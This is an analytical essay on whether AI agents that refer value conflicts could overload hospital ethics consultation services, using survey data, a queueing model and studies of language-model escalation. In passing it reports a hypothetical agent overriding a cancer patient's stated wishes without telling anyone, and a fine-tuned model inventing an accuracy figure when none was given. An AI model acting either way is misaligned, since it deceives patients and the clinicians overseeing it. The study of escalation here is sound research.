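# Could AI-generated escalations overload hospital ethics services?

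## What ethics services do and how AI agents might call on them

Many large hospitals have an ethics service, which may be one consultant, a small team or a committee. It advises or mediates when people disagree about what ought to be done for a patient, work usually called ethics consultation. *Ethics Consultation*, a primer by Fox, Berkowitz and colleagues for the hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), gives the purpose of this work as helping patients, clinicians and others resolve ethical concerns. So far the requests have come from people, such as a doctor who disagrees with a family or a nurse who thinks a treatment has become cruel. Hospitals are now bringing in AI systems that read records, draft documents and send messages, and a hospital could instruct such a system to refer any moral disagreement it finds to the ethics service. The system might refer far more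 disagreements than the service has time to handle.

### From request to follow-up

The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Ethics Case Consultation Summary* (2007), a form for ethics consultants, includes a completed sample that sets out each step of their work. In this fictional case, Dr Zelda Button, who runs an intensive care unit, asks her hospital's ethics service for help with a patient's son.

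The patient, Benjamin Ruiz, is 72, has tuberculosis and depends on a ventilator. He is too confused to make decisions, and his wife has left the decisions to their only child, Robert. Robert wants his father to have treatments from the teachings of Edgar Cayce, a psychic who died in 1945: apple brandy fumes through the breathing tube, a mixture of figs, cornmeal and milk through the feeding tube, and olive oil rubs. Dr Button fears that the fumes will harm the equipment or the patient and that the mixture will clog the feeding tube.

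The first step is intake, where a nurse and a physician from the ethics service restate the dispute as a question. They ask whether the team may refuse, given that it wants to respect the son as surrogate (the person who decides for a patient who cannot) but also has professional standards to keep. Some requests end at intake. PALTmed, the US association for long-term care medicine, advises consultants to ask at this stage whether the problem is a genuine ethical dilemma or belongs elsewhere.

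The two consultants then read the medical record and find no advance directive (a written statement of the treatment a patient would want). They interview Dr Button, a junior doctor, a nurse, the wife and the son, and they check VA policy and the published literature. Two days after the request, they bring all five together. The meeting does not go especially well, and Robert thinks the team is "closed minded". In their written summary, the consultants reject the option of granting all the requests because some of the therapies would probably cause harm. They recommend negotiating a plan that includes only the safe ones, perhaps starting with a trial of the olive oil, and suggest a social worker or chaplain for the family. Nobody has agreed to anything by the end, and the consultants plan to check back with the team and the family in a week.

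Fox and colleagues teach this sequence under the acronym CASES: clarify the request, assemble the information, synthesize it, explain the synthesis to the people involved, and support the process afterwards. Practice elsewhere is looser. The systematic review *Domains of quality for clinical ethics case consultation* describes consultations that range from a phone call to a meeting between the full family and a committee. Volunteers run them in some places and professionals in others.

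Much of the value of an ethics consultation can come from talking with the people involved. In *Mrs. Garritson's Family Struggles to Let Go*, Pferdehirt (2026) recalls a consultation he led for an 88-year-old woman with end-stage dementia and failing organs. Relatives reported that she had never wanted to linger, yet the family insisted on full resuscitation if her heart stopped. When the ethics service asked why, her eldest son said that Sunday was Mother's Day and everyone hoped to spend one more with her. The consultants suggested that Mother's Day could be any day. The family celebrated it the next day, and the team withdrew life support the day after. A careful reader could have found the disagreement in the chart, but the consultants helped resolve it by talking with the family.

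### Who may ask, and who decides

Hospitals differ in who can request an ethics consultation. At the Brigham, a teaching hospital in Boston, any clinician, patient or relative may page the ethics service at any hour without a physician's order, according to Brigham Clinical Ethics Case Review's *Life and Death are Not My Decision* (2019). *Characterization of patients requiring inpatient hospital ethics consults* examined consultations from 2017 to 2021 at the University of California, Irvine, where the treating team started them.

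The channel for requests also affects who can make them. In an article on response times, Kusterbeck reports that Johns Hopkins Hospital takes requests from staff through the secure chat in its records system. The hospital decided against an electronic order because only authorized prescribers can place one, and it wants nurses and social workers to be able to ask too. Patients can page the service, call its office or ask a member of the clinical team to make the request.

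Ethics consultants do not normally issue binding decisions, according to the medical news outlet HCPLive (2026). *The nurse practitioner ethicist* describes the consultant's main goal as helping people reach a resolution, not choosing the treatment. In the Ruiz case, the VA's consultants name Dr Button as the rightful decision maker because the dispute is about which treatments are medically sound. If it had been about choosing among acceptable treatments, the decision would have been the son's.

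### What an AI agent does in a hospital

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks, such as reading a record, drafting an order and sending a message. In *Reimagining Bioethics in the Era of AI Agents*, Stroud and Sharp (2026) define agents similarly, adding that they work "with limited human oversight". They write that hospitals already use agents to support diagnosis and medical decisions, clinical notes, appointment scheduling, and triage (sorting patients by urgency). At Stanford Health Care, one system passes clinical questions to another that draws evidence from real-world patient data, according to TechTarget's *Stanford Health Care deploys AI agents to access personalized RWE*.

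It is harder to say how common agents are. The urgent-care journal JUCM cites a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA) in which 81% of physicians reported using AI in their work, about double the share in 2023. That figure covers AI in general, so it includes doctors who only ask a chatbot questions and have not deployed an agent. On 13 October 2026 the AMA released a framework for agents with clinical functions. *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, in the National Law Review, reports that under the framework each provider should define what an agent may do and which people or bodies oversee it. The framework is not binding, so a hospital can choose whether to name its ethics service as one of those bodies.

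An agent in clinical care works under instructions from several sources, and sometimes no action satisfies all of them. *To have done everything* (Looijaard and Nortjé, 2023) describes a real case of this. "Bob", a man in his eighties with dementia and blood cancer, was in a Texas intensive care unit. His living will asked for life-sustaining treatment even in a terminal condition. His son "Sam", who held medical power of attorney, wanted the painful fluid in Bob's body drained. The physicians had ruled out draining it because Bob could bleed to death, and they thought continued life support would prolong his suffering. State law, as Looijaard and Nortjé read it, exposed the physicians to criminal liability if they withheld care on their own authority.

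No agent took part in Bob's care. If an agent had been drafting his daily orders, its inputs would have been Bob's document, his son's demand, the doctors' judgement and the hospital's legal position, and no draft could have complied with all four. The people involved resolved the conflict by talking. An ethicist asked Sam to describe his father's condition, had the doctors correct his mistakes, and then asked what Bob would have valued. Sam answered that his father would want him to do the logical thing, and agreed to comfort care.

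A value conflict is a disagreement about what ought to be done that medical facts alone can't settle. It can be between people or between principles. Many disagreements in a medical record are not value conflicts. Mrs Garritson's kidney specialist said she would need continuous dialysis, and her lung specialist warned that sitting her up for it would probably collapse her lungs. That was a medical problem for doctors to assess. But there was a value conflict over whether to attempt resuscitation because her family wanted it, when she had said she did not want to linger.

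### Four events that are easy to run together

Between an agent's reading of a record like Bob's and an ethicist's meeting with a son like Sam, four separate things have to happen.

1. The agent notices a tension. This means only that the model's processing identifies two instructions or interests that conflict. Nobody else need ever learn of it.
2. The agent raises a flag: it reports, in a log, a note or a message, that the case may contain a value conflict.
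3. The flagged case goes to a human who must look at it. This is escalation, and the human may be a nurse, the attending physician or an ethicist.
4. A consultation opens, because the ethics service has accepted the case and started work on it.

The process can stop after any of these steps. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent in charge of a 67-year-old patient with pancreatic cancer who wants aggressive treatment whatever the odds. The agent has the patient's wishes among its inputs but gives more weight to the risks and recommends palliative care. At most, the agent has noticed a conflict, and no one else learns of it. In a second version, the agent gives the aggressive treatment, and the patient dies of its effects.

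To prevent silent choices of this kind, Bisson and colleagues want every medical agent to consult an "ethical reasoning module", software that reviews the agent's decisions and keeps an auditable record of the trade-offs, which is a store of flags in the terms above. When a case crosses a preset clinical limit, such as a high-risk or irreversible intervention, the practitioner, the patient or the patient's proxy must step in. Ethics committees have a separate role, reviewing what agents have decided. Bisson and colleagues concede that the documented trade-offs "may be excessive" and ask for tools that keep reviewers from becoming a bottleneck. This comes close to the overload worry, but they do not estimate how many trade-offs a committee would face.

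An AI's recommendation to consult an ethics service adds to the service's workload only if it leads to a request. In 2024 the bioethicist Craig Klugman gave Google's Gemini a set of hypothetical cases, some simple and some complex. Gemini recommended an ethics consultation for every one, according to *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* (Kusterbeck, 2024). Klugman called the experiment informal, and a 2024 chatbot is weak evidence about a 2026 agent. The recommendations went only to Klugman, so they created no work for an ethics service, but the same output from an agent that could contact the service directly would have produced a request each time.

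### The overload worry in its simplest form

An agent that is already reading a record can look for value conflicts with almost no extra work. The Ruiz consultation, by contrast, took two consultants, five interviews, a literature check, a written summary and a meeting of seven people. If that meeting lasted an hour (the VA's sample doesn't give its length), the meeting alone took seven person-hours.

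A little arithmetic separates two kinds of cost. Let E be the number of cases that agents escalate to the ethics service in a week and t the time someone there needs to look at each. Let C be the number of consultations that open and h the staff hours each one takes. The weekly load from agents is then

E × t + C × h.

Suppose, for illustration, that agents escalate 120 cases a week and that each needs ten minutes at intake. Intake alone would take 20 hours a week, even if the service turned every case away. Strict intake limits C but does not reduce E.

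Human requesters keep E low without anyone planning it. Kusterbeck observes in the article on response times that it is safe to assume anyone who contacts an ethicist has a pressing concern. Services promise fast responses on that assumption. At WMed Health, an academic medical practice in Michigan, ethicists answer every page within an hour, day and night, and usually within minutes. Johns Hopkins aims to respond within 15 minutes. An agent's flag gives no such assurance that anyone at the bedside is worried, and an unknown share of flags would be false alarms. If services made the same promise to agents, the on-call ethicist could have time for little else.

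### What bioethicists have proposed

Most published proposals have AI agents assist ethicists. In an August 2026 editorial in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, Stroud and Sharp expect hospitals to push for agents in ethics work to save money, and they urge ethicists to decide in advance which uses they will accept. An agent might summarize a patient's record, find relevant laws and policies, draft the note after a family meeting, or interview relatives to gather their accounts and clarify the patient's values. Stroud and Sharp also mention a system by Dutta Roy that applies several ethical frameworks to one case, which an ethicist might use as a second opinion. They do not discuss whether agents elsewhere in the hospital will send ethicists more cases.

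If these tools work, they lower h, the hours per consultation, but probably not by much in hard cases, because summarising a chart faster does not shorten the meetings. Benjamin Krohmal, who directs an ethics centre at a Washington hospital, told Kusterbeck in 2024 that speaking with patients, their representatives and the clinical team very often resolves disputes that had looked entrenched, or reveals facts that change the answer. He did not think a language model could do that yet.

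Some bioethicists fear that AI will lead clinicians to use ethics services less. Klugman worried that clinicians would ask a machine and skip the human consultation, partly because an algorithm is easier to ignore than a colleague who has written in the chart. *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* discusses proposals for software that would take over the ethicist's consulting role, which appeal to hospitals because even a small ethics programme needs specialist staff. The review *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* collected arguments for and against from 44 papers. Supporters hope that AI will predict more accurately what a patient would have wanted, while critics doubt that it can deliberate at all and expect it to repeat existing biases. This debate is about AI as an adviser, which could just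 as well reduce an ethics service's workload. The concern about overload is about agents that refer cases onward, and these agents have had much less attention.

Common safety advice could lead hospitals to instruct agents to refer cases. In Catholic Health World, the ethicist Gremmels recommends giving agents very specific goals and instructions that mimic moral boundaries, with explicit triggers for a hard stop. Someone then has to decide what happens next. If a hospital has not specified who decides, its agents' cases may go to the ethics service by default.

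### Has any hospital done this?

Searches of the web, news, PubMed and preprints in late 2026 found no hospital where AI agents file ethics requests on their own. A hospital could be doing this without having published anything, but for now the overload is only a forecast.

Even so, the channels are partly in place. *Electronic Orders, Education Boost Requests for Ethics Consults* describes an institution where clinicians can request a consultation by electronic order, and patients and families can request one through the patient portal, the website where they see their records and write to staff. An agent with permission to place orders could submit the electronic order. An agent might be able to use the portal even without the hospital's consent. Bruce (2026), in *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*, reports that Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare,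 expects patients to send their own agents, and that health systems will have to choose between blocking them and building their own. The article is about appointments, but an agent that can book a visit through a patient's portal account may also be able to reach the ethics request form, if the portal has one.

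## How much work an ethics service can take

Whether AI agents could overload an ethics service depends on its current workload and spare time, both of which vary enormously among US hospitals.

### How many consultations hospitals do

The best national figures come from Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*. They drew a random sample of 600 general hospitals, weighted towards large ones, and in 2017 and 2018 questioned the person most involved in ethics at each. They estimated that US hospitals do about 68,000 case consultations (consultations about a particular current patient) a year, 94% more than the 35,000 in a similar survey from 2000. But the median ethics service did only 3 a year, the same as in 2000.

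The total could double while the median stayed the same because almost all the growth was in hospitals with 400 beds or more. These are a tenth of all hospitals, but the survey's averages suggest that they do nearly half of all consultations. Half of US general hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and more than a quarter of the ethics services in those hospitals had no cases in the previous year.

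The Clinical Ethics Consultation Benchmarking Collaborative, a group of ethicists, collected 2021 data from 330 hospitals. *The Clinical Ethics Consultation Benchmarking Collaborative Initial Findings* (Health Care Ethics USA, 2024) reports averages that also rise with hospital size, and in the largest hospitals they are about twice the survey's.

| Beds | Median per year, Fox and colleagues | Mean per year, Fox and colleagues | Mean per year, benchmarking data |
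|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 1 | 1.7 | from under 1 to about 6 |
| 100–199 | 4 | 15.8 | 12 |
| 200–299 | 6 | 16.7 | 30 |
| 300–399 | 14 | 27.5 | 31 |
| 400–499 | 26.5 | 65.0 | 72 |
| 500 or more | 32 | 74.5 | almost 160 |

Part of the gap probably comes from which hospitals answered. The collaborative advertised its questionnaire on ethicists' mailing lists, and only 27 hospitals with 500 or more beds replied, so busy services with good records may be over-represented. Hospitals also count consultations differently. *How Does Your Ethics Program Compare* reports that some include even an informal phone call.

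So the median of 3 and the average of 160 describe different kinds of hospital. The median is typical of a small hospital whose committee hears from someone every few months. The average fits a large hospital whose busy service opens about three cases a week. In the Greenwall Foundation's *After 20 Years, Concerns About Hospital Ethics Consultation Services Remain* (2021), Fox calls small and large hospitals "two completely different worlds".

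A large number of AI-generated flags would affect small and large hospitals differently. In *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals*, Danis, Fox and colleagues (2021) used the same survey to ask ethics programmes about their greatest challenge. Among hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, half named underuse. A few accurate flags might help such a hospital, but its ethics programme runs on an average of 5.6 person-hours a week, and accepting one flag a week would raise a typical caseload from one a year to more than fifty. Among hospitals with 500 beds or more, 63% named a shortage of time, money or staff, which any extra cases would worsen.

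In the survey, about 59% of case consultations involve conflict, which an agent would presumably look for. Patients and families never request a consultation in 56% of hospitals, although every hospital surveyed lets anyone involved in a case ask for one. Some disagreements may therefore never reach an ethics service. If agents found them, the service would have new work, including some it should already have been doing.

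### More staff, more consultations

Large hospitals do more consultations, but size itself explains little of the difference. Members of the survey team used a regression to estimate how several factors each relate to consultation volume. Size, teaching status and urban location affected volume through staffing, and the number of full-time ethics staff mattered most. The researchers concluded that ethics consultation is "supply-sensitive care", meaning that hospitals use more of it when more is available.

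Other settings show a similar pattern. Across 104 children's hospitals, *Demand and Supply* (2023) found that consultation volume was associated with paid ethics time but had no statistically significant link to hospital size. *Relevance of clinical ethics support services in specialized outpatient palliative care teams* (2026) surveyed hospices and outpatient palliative care teams. Most held fewer than five ethics consultations a year, and those with a trained ethics consultant on the team held more.

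These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way if hospitals hire ethicists because requests have risen. But Walter, who worked on the study of children's hospitals, suggests a plausible mechanism in *Making More Protected Time for Clinical Ethics Work*. Paid time may let ethicists teach clinicians to raise concerns before they reach a crisis. Relias Media's *Data Tell the Story of Ethics’ Increasing Workload* reports that North York General Hospital in Toronto had 131 consultations in 2017, when it had a full-time ethicist. After the post went to half-time, consultations fell for two years and then rose to 102. One hospital proves little, but the drop is what we would expect if staffing affects the number of consultations.

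If that explanation is right, requests from people fall when ethicists are overstretched, because the ethicists teach less and visit fewer wards, and fewer clinicians think of calling them. An AI agent with a standing instruction to refer value conflicts would keep referring them however busy the ethicists were. Nobody has measured this difference, but it is a good reason not to assume that agents' requests would level off as people's might.

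### Staff and hours

Danis and colleagues found that an average of 11 people per hospital did ethics work, and that 8 of them spent less than an hour a week on it. Only 5.9% of hospitals had anyone working on ethics full-time. Hospitals with 500 beds or more averaged 104 person-hours a week and paid for about one full-time post. These totals include teaching, policy and committee work as well as consultations.

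It's harder to find out how long one consultation takes. *Ethics Service Uses RVUs to Quantify the Work of Consultants* describes how a group at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston tried to measure this by timing five activities: gathering information, meeting the people involved, making recommendations, following up and writing in the chart. The group stopped using time as its measure because experienced consultants finished faster than trainees and so appeared to be doing less work.

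The 330 benchmarking hospitals had the equivalent of 66 full-time posts for 9,759 consultations, or about 147 consultations per post. For *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for*, Wasserman, Brummett and Navin (2023) surveyed 133 ethics consultants. On average, they spent 44.7% of their ethics work on consultation, 25.9% on education and 16.1% on policy review. Applying the 44.7% to a working year of 2,080 hours gives a rough estimate of 6 hours per consultation. That is probably too low, because it leaves out the hours of unpaid staff, and many of these hospitals had no paid ethics staff.

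The survey data give a much higher figure. If large hospitals spend 44.7% of their 104 weekly person-hours on 74.5 consultations a year, each consultation takes about 32 person-hours. That may be too high, since people who only sit on an ethics committee probably spend less of their time on cases than professional ethicists do. Many consultations are also less thorough than the Ruiz one. In 57% of hospitals, most consultations do not include a formal meeting.

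Reports from individual hospitals agree better on how many cases one paid post can support:

- Milton S. Hershey Medical Center in Pennsylvania, with 550 beds, did about 65 consultations a year on half a post, according to Relias Media's *Ethics Services Report Unprecedented Surge in Demand for Consultations*. That is equivalent to 130 for a full post.
- North York's 102 consultations on half a post are equivalent to 204.
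- Kusterbeck (2024), in *Ethicists May Face Cuts in FTEs, Less Protected Ethics Time*, describes a hospital where two full-time ethicists and a coordinator handled more than 400 a year, or at least 200 per ethicist.

Mark Repenshek, an ethics executive at the Catholic health system Ascension, argues in *Hiring Clinical Ethicists* (Health Care Ethics USA, 2021) that a hospital with 25,000 admissions and more than 125 consultations a year needs at least one full-time ethicist. He bases this largely on experience.

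### An example hospital

An invented hospital, called the example hospital from here on, makes the effect of extra cases easier to calculate. Assume that it has:

- 500 beds;
- 25,000 admissions a year;
- 160 ethics consultations a year, or 3.1 a week;
- room for 4 consultations a week.

These figures are assumptions, but all are plausible. The 160 is close to the benchmarking average for the largest hospitals, and the admissions match Repenshek's illustration. Capacity for four cases a week is 208 a year, about what one paid ethicist handled at the busier hospitals above. If the ethics staff work 104 person-hours a week and spend 44.7% of them, or 46 hours, on consultation, they have just under 12 person-hours for each of the four cases, which lies between the two estimates.

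The example hospital does more ethics consultations than most hospitals of its size, since the median service in the survey's largest group did 32 a year. A service with fewer consultations would not necessarily have more spare capacity, because it might also have fewer staff.

### When the queue stops clearing

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for how long a case stays open on average:

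time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity and arrivals are in cases per week, so the formula gives time in system in weeks. That time runs from the request to the end of the consultation, so it includes both the wait and the work. With 3.1 arrivals per week and a capacity of 4, the result is 1/(4 − 3.1), or about 1.1 weeks. This is plausible for a real service and close to the length of the Ruiz consultation, including its planned follow-up.

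As arrivals increase, the time a case spends in the system grows slowly at first and then very fast. It is two weeks at 3.5 arrivals a week and five weeks at 3.8. The average number of open cases, which is arrivals multiplied by time in system, rises from between 3 and 4 at 3.1 arrivals a week to 19 at 3.8. That increase in arrivals is only 0.7 cases a week, or about one extra case for every 690 admissions.

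Above 4 arrivals a week, the formula no longer applies because the queue never settles at an average length. If the ethics service accepts five extra cases a week from agents' flags, about one for every hundred admissions, arrivals rise to 8.1 a week against a capacity of 4. The backlog then grows by 4.1 cases a week and reaches about 213 in a year. A new request made then would have more than a year's work ahead of it.

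The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The service works like a single consultant who takes one case at a time, in order of arrival.
- Requests come at random around a steady average, whatever the length of the queue.
- The time per case also varies at random, with many short cases and a few very long ones (an exponential distribution).
- Nobody withdraws a request.
- The pattern lasts long enough for the averages to settle.

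The assumption that cases arrive at random seems fair. Joseph Sayegh, who administers Baylor's ethics centre, compares an ethicist to an emergency physician, who has no control over who comes through the door. Other assumptions are less realistic. Real services take urgent cases first and often have several open at once. Case lengths may also vary less than the formula assumes. If every case took exactly the same time, the five weeks at 3.8 arrivals would fall to about 2.6.

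The result for five extra cases a week is more reliable because it requires only subtraction. Even with room for six cases a week, the example hospital would be about 109 cases behind after a year.

In practice no hospital would have 213 patients waiting for an ethicist, because patients die, go home or receive the disputed treatment while they wait. Most of the backlog would be decisions that people made without the consultation.

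Escalated cases take up the service's time even when it rejects them. Reviewing the 120 escalated cases a week in the earlier illustration, at ten minutes each, would take 20 of the example hospital's 46 hours for consultation, leaving enough time for about 2.3 cases a week. People are still making 3.1 requests a week, so the backlog would grow even if the service turned away all the agents' cases. On these assumptions, about 63 rejected cases a week would use up all the service's spare time. A hospital could allow for this by raising its agents' threshold for escalation as the queue lengthens.

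### What gives way first

Teaching and policy work would probably suffer before patients had to wait, because a lecture is easier to postpone than a dispute in intensive care. Rebecca Volpe, who directs the service at Hershey, told Relias Media that whenever the ethics pager goes off, the consultants are "without exception in the middle of something else". One programme in the survey by Danis and colleagues reported that demand had grown faster than its funding and it could neither meet the demand nor teach staff more widely.

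The example hospital could divert a lot of time in this way. At just under 12 person-hours each, 8.1 cases a week would take about 94 of its 104 hours. If the staff gave up nearly all their other work, they could absorb the five extra cases and still finish a case in a little over a week on average, so a hospital that tracked only response times would not notice the lost work.

The lost teaching could increase later demand. Jason Wasserman, the first author of the survey of ethicists, told Kusterbeck that educating clinicians about good practice should eventually lead to fewer and simpler consultations. But when ethicists at Houston Methodist Hospital ran an education campaign that also promoted their service, consultations rose from 120 in 2011 to 450 in 2013. The effect may depend on whether clinicians learn to settle problems themselves or mainly learn whom to call.

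Consultations may also get shorter or involve fewer people. Fox and colleagues found some signs of this between 2000 and 2018. The share of hospitals that generally used a single consultant doubled from 9% to 18.6%, and the share that often or always spoke one-to-one with the patient or family fell from 78% to 70%. But more services observed the patient directly and wrote detailed notes, and the typical case still involved four people. National volume nearly doubled without a clear fall in thoroughness, but this increase took place over 18 years, and services would have less time to adapt to a sudden influx.

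Once an ethics service had no other work left to drop, its consultations would be delayed. Even a few days' delay would be a real change at a hospital like the University of California, Irvine, where the ethics and treating teams usually met within 24 hours of a request, according to *Characterization of patients requiring inpatient hospital ethics consults*. A service can protect its response time by refusing more cases. Hershey's consultants already send questions about legal risk to the hospital's risk managers, which is sensible because those questions aren't theirs to answer. Under heavier pressure, they could also turn away genuine ethical disputes that look minor on first reading.

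Hospitals may not hire more ethicists when consultation volume rises. Fox and colleagues found that the share of hospitals that considered their funding for ethics consultation sufficient fell from 83% to 56.5% between the two surveys. Among hospitals with 500 beds or more, it was 32%. In Relias Media's *Ethics Consultations Gap Widening Between Small and Large Hospitals*, Fox says that workload in large hospitals may be growing faster than financial support. North York did not regain the other half of its post after its volume recovered to 102 consultations, and the hospital with more than 400 consultations a year cut its ethics programme.

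Volunteer services could lose capacity as their workload increased. Boulder Community Health in Colorado has run a volunteer service for 30 years, and its nine members handle about five consultations a month. Ryan Nash, who directs the bioethics division at Ohio State University's medical school, told Relias Media that daily consultations quickly drive volunteers away, and that a volunteer group cannot handle 300 or more a year. Five accepted AI flags a week would add 260 cases a year to those requested by people at the hospital.

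## Why agents may flag more conflicts than ethicists can see

The example hospital can handle less than one extra ethics consultation a week. Whether AI agents would exceed that depends on how many value conflicts arise and how readily the agents report them. No study has measured this for ethics referrals, but research on hospital rounds and on language models gives some idea.

### Value conflicts in ordinary care

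*Frequency of Ethical Issues on a Hospitalist Teaching Service* (McCarthy, Real de Asua and colleagues, 2019) describes a study at an 862-bed teaching hospital in New York. Doctors from the ethics committee joined the morning rounds of general medical teams and noted every conflict of values or preferences among patients, families and staff. They found at least one conflict involving 77 of the 270 patients (28.5%). Many of these conflicts were about everyday matters, such as the goals of treatment, a refused biopsy or a discharge plan. Only four of the 113 issues they recorded concerned withholding or stopping life-sustaining treatment. Five of the 270 patients (1.9%) had had a formal ethics consultation.

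In 65 of the 77 cases, the patient's medical team had noticed the problem. The doctors saw far more conflicts than they referred. McCarthy and colleagues suspect that they refer too few, because some doubt that ethicists can help and others don't recognise problems that ethicists could help with. But Relias Media, reporting on the study, notes that not every ethical issue needs a consultation, and one conversation on the ward can often settle a disagreement about a discharge date.

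An agent instructed to refer value conflicts might refer every one it detects. If the New York rate held at the example hospital, 7,125 of its 25,000 admissions a year would involve a value conflict. The hospital does 160 consultations a year. The rate might be lower among surgical or maternity patients, whom the study left out. The overall rate might also be higher than the study found, because the observers attended only morning rounds and did not interview families or nurses.

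Other surveys also find many more ethical problems than consultations. *Prevalence of Ethical Issues in Patients with Advanced Cancer* found at least one ethical issue in 20.7% of patients, and disagreements about how much treatment to give were most often within the family. In *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests*, a survey at the University of California, San Diego, 92% of the physicians who responded had faced an ethical dilemma, but only 51% had ever requested a consultation. Only a tenth of the physicians responded, so those interested in ethics may be over-represented.

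People also use "ethical dilemma" for problems that an ethics consultant can do little about. In *The first nationwide study on facing and solving ethical dilemmas*, 70% of 485 staff at Slovenian hospitals said they faced ethical dilemmas frequently or very frequently. Common examples included waiting times for treatment and poor relations between colleagues, and an agent that reads staff messages would find many cases of both.

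### How readily language models hand over a decision

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested when language models act on their own judgement and when they pass the decision to a person. Eight models from four families had to predict the outcomes in four sets of recorded human decisions: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate more highly.

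In each test, the model first received a case and a sentence reporting how accurately a simple statistical rule predicted similar cases. One such sentence reported that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model made a prediction and gave a one-sentence reason. It then saw its prediction again and had to either act on it or escalate to a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran 250 cases in most conditions and plotted how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy.

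All the models escalated less as accuracy rose, but they started from very different levels. To compare them, the researchers fitted a straight line to each model's results and found the accuracy at which that model would escalate half the time.

| Family | Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
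| Qwen | Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |

GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B kept acting on most of their predictions until accuracy fell to about 54%, little better than chance. Four models still escalated half the time when accuracy was above 91%. A figure over 100% means the fitted line never fell to one half, even at perfect accuracy. Neither size nor family predicted how readily a model escalated. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, but the smaller OpenAI model escalated more readily than the larger one.

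A model's confidence did not reliably indicate how often it would escalate, either. The researchers removed the accuracy signal and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while average true accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate but was still among the models that escalated most.

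DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju were able to change this behaviour. They told two models that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation, which makes it best to escalate whenever accuracy is below 75%. With this instruction and extra reasoning time, the share of correct choices rose from 62% to 79% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 65% to 87% for GPT-5-mini. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of this calculation made its choices almost perfect. But when the fine-tuned model wasn't given an accuracy figure, it made one up, usually too high, and its score fell to about 84%. An agent would have no such figure in a dispute like the one over Benjamin Ruiz's care.

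In a task closer to ethics, reported in an appendix, six of the models had to predict whom survey respondents would save when a self-driving car was about to crash. They escalated between 68% and 100% of the time, and the accuracy signal made little difference. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju consider this appropriate, since such dilemmas have no objectively correct answer. The models may have escalated so often partly because they predicted these choices poorly, with accuracies of about 40% to 71%. But poor accuracy can't fully explain the result for Qwen3.5-9B. With the signal, it was right 61% of the time and escalated 68% of cases, while in the other tasks it escalated less than half the time at that accuracy. Moral content may therefore raise escalation by itself.

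These results may not carry over to hospitals, because most of the models were small, none of the tasks was clinical ethics, and choosing whether to hand over one's own yes-or-no prediction differs from spotting a family dispute in a patient's record. If they did carry over, agents would escalate most of the value conflicts they met. A safer conclusion is that a hospital could greatly change its volume of flags just by switching models.

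### Newer tests in health care

Later tests use medical cases, although none uses value conflicts. They disagree about which way agents err.

The best evidence against an overload comes from *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which tested five small open models on 400 short synthetic episodes, such as a refill request or a call to a nurse line. Information in the episodes could be missing, out of date, contradictory or late, and the models chose whether to answer, ask a question, decline or escalate. Even when prompted to check for these problems, the models missed between 32% and 97% of the escalations that the test required, and they escalated needlessly in at most 2% of the other episodes. Often they identified the danger but chose a milder response. One model listed the symptoms of an overactive thyroid in a patient who wanted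 more thyroid medicine, then only asked for clarification. Agents like these would leave most ethics services with as few cases as they have now. However, a single author decided the correct answers, and the test included no leading commercial model.

In *IyawoBench v2.0*, Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026) tested three models on 200 synthetic fever cases based on patterns in Nigerian clinics, and found errors that both overstated and understated urgency. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught every emergency, but it referred nearly half of the patients whom the clinic could have treated. It marked 85% of those who needed a referral that day as needing one immediately. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, kept 95% of the mild cases at the clinic, but gave 77 of the 100 emergencies a less urgent referral than they needed.

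Among stronger models, larger ones did not always do better. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents that talk to patients, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 36% of the triage assessments, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash passed 60%. Agents of every strength reliably escalated obvious emergencies but struggled when the urgency was hidden. The same model might question one patient thoroughly and act too early with the next. Value conflicts are probably more like the hidden cases than the obvious ones.

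In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) report the test closest to real hospital work. Their company, AnsibleHealth, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.6 to sort blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings that patients take at home. The agent could search each patient's records and had instructions not to escalate merely because someone had a long-standing disease. It still flagged 14% of the readings that most of the human reviewers thought needed no prompt action. It rated readings as more urgent than the reviewers did in 22.5% of cases and as less urgent in 8.1%.

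Some of those flags may have been right. Two physicians re-examined the 17 cases where the agent's rating most exceeded the reviewers' and in the end upheld the agent's rating in all 17. The same could happen in ethics. In the New York study, 12 of the 77 patients had an issue that only the visiting observers noticed, so an ethicist might find some value in a flag that the ward team thought needless.

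### Why designers may prefer too many flags

A hospital can adjust how readily its agents escalate, and its choice will depend partly on whether it worries more about missed disputes or needless flags. If an agent misses a dispute that ends in a lawsuit, its log will show that it had the relevant note. A needless flag takes some of an ethicist's time but rarely leads to a complaint. Hospitals and vendors will probably prefer needless flags, especially since most of the extra work falls to the ethics service. This is an inference about incentives, but two of the medical tests show what happens when designers treat one mistake as worse than the other.

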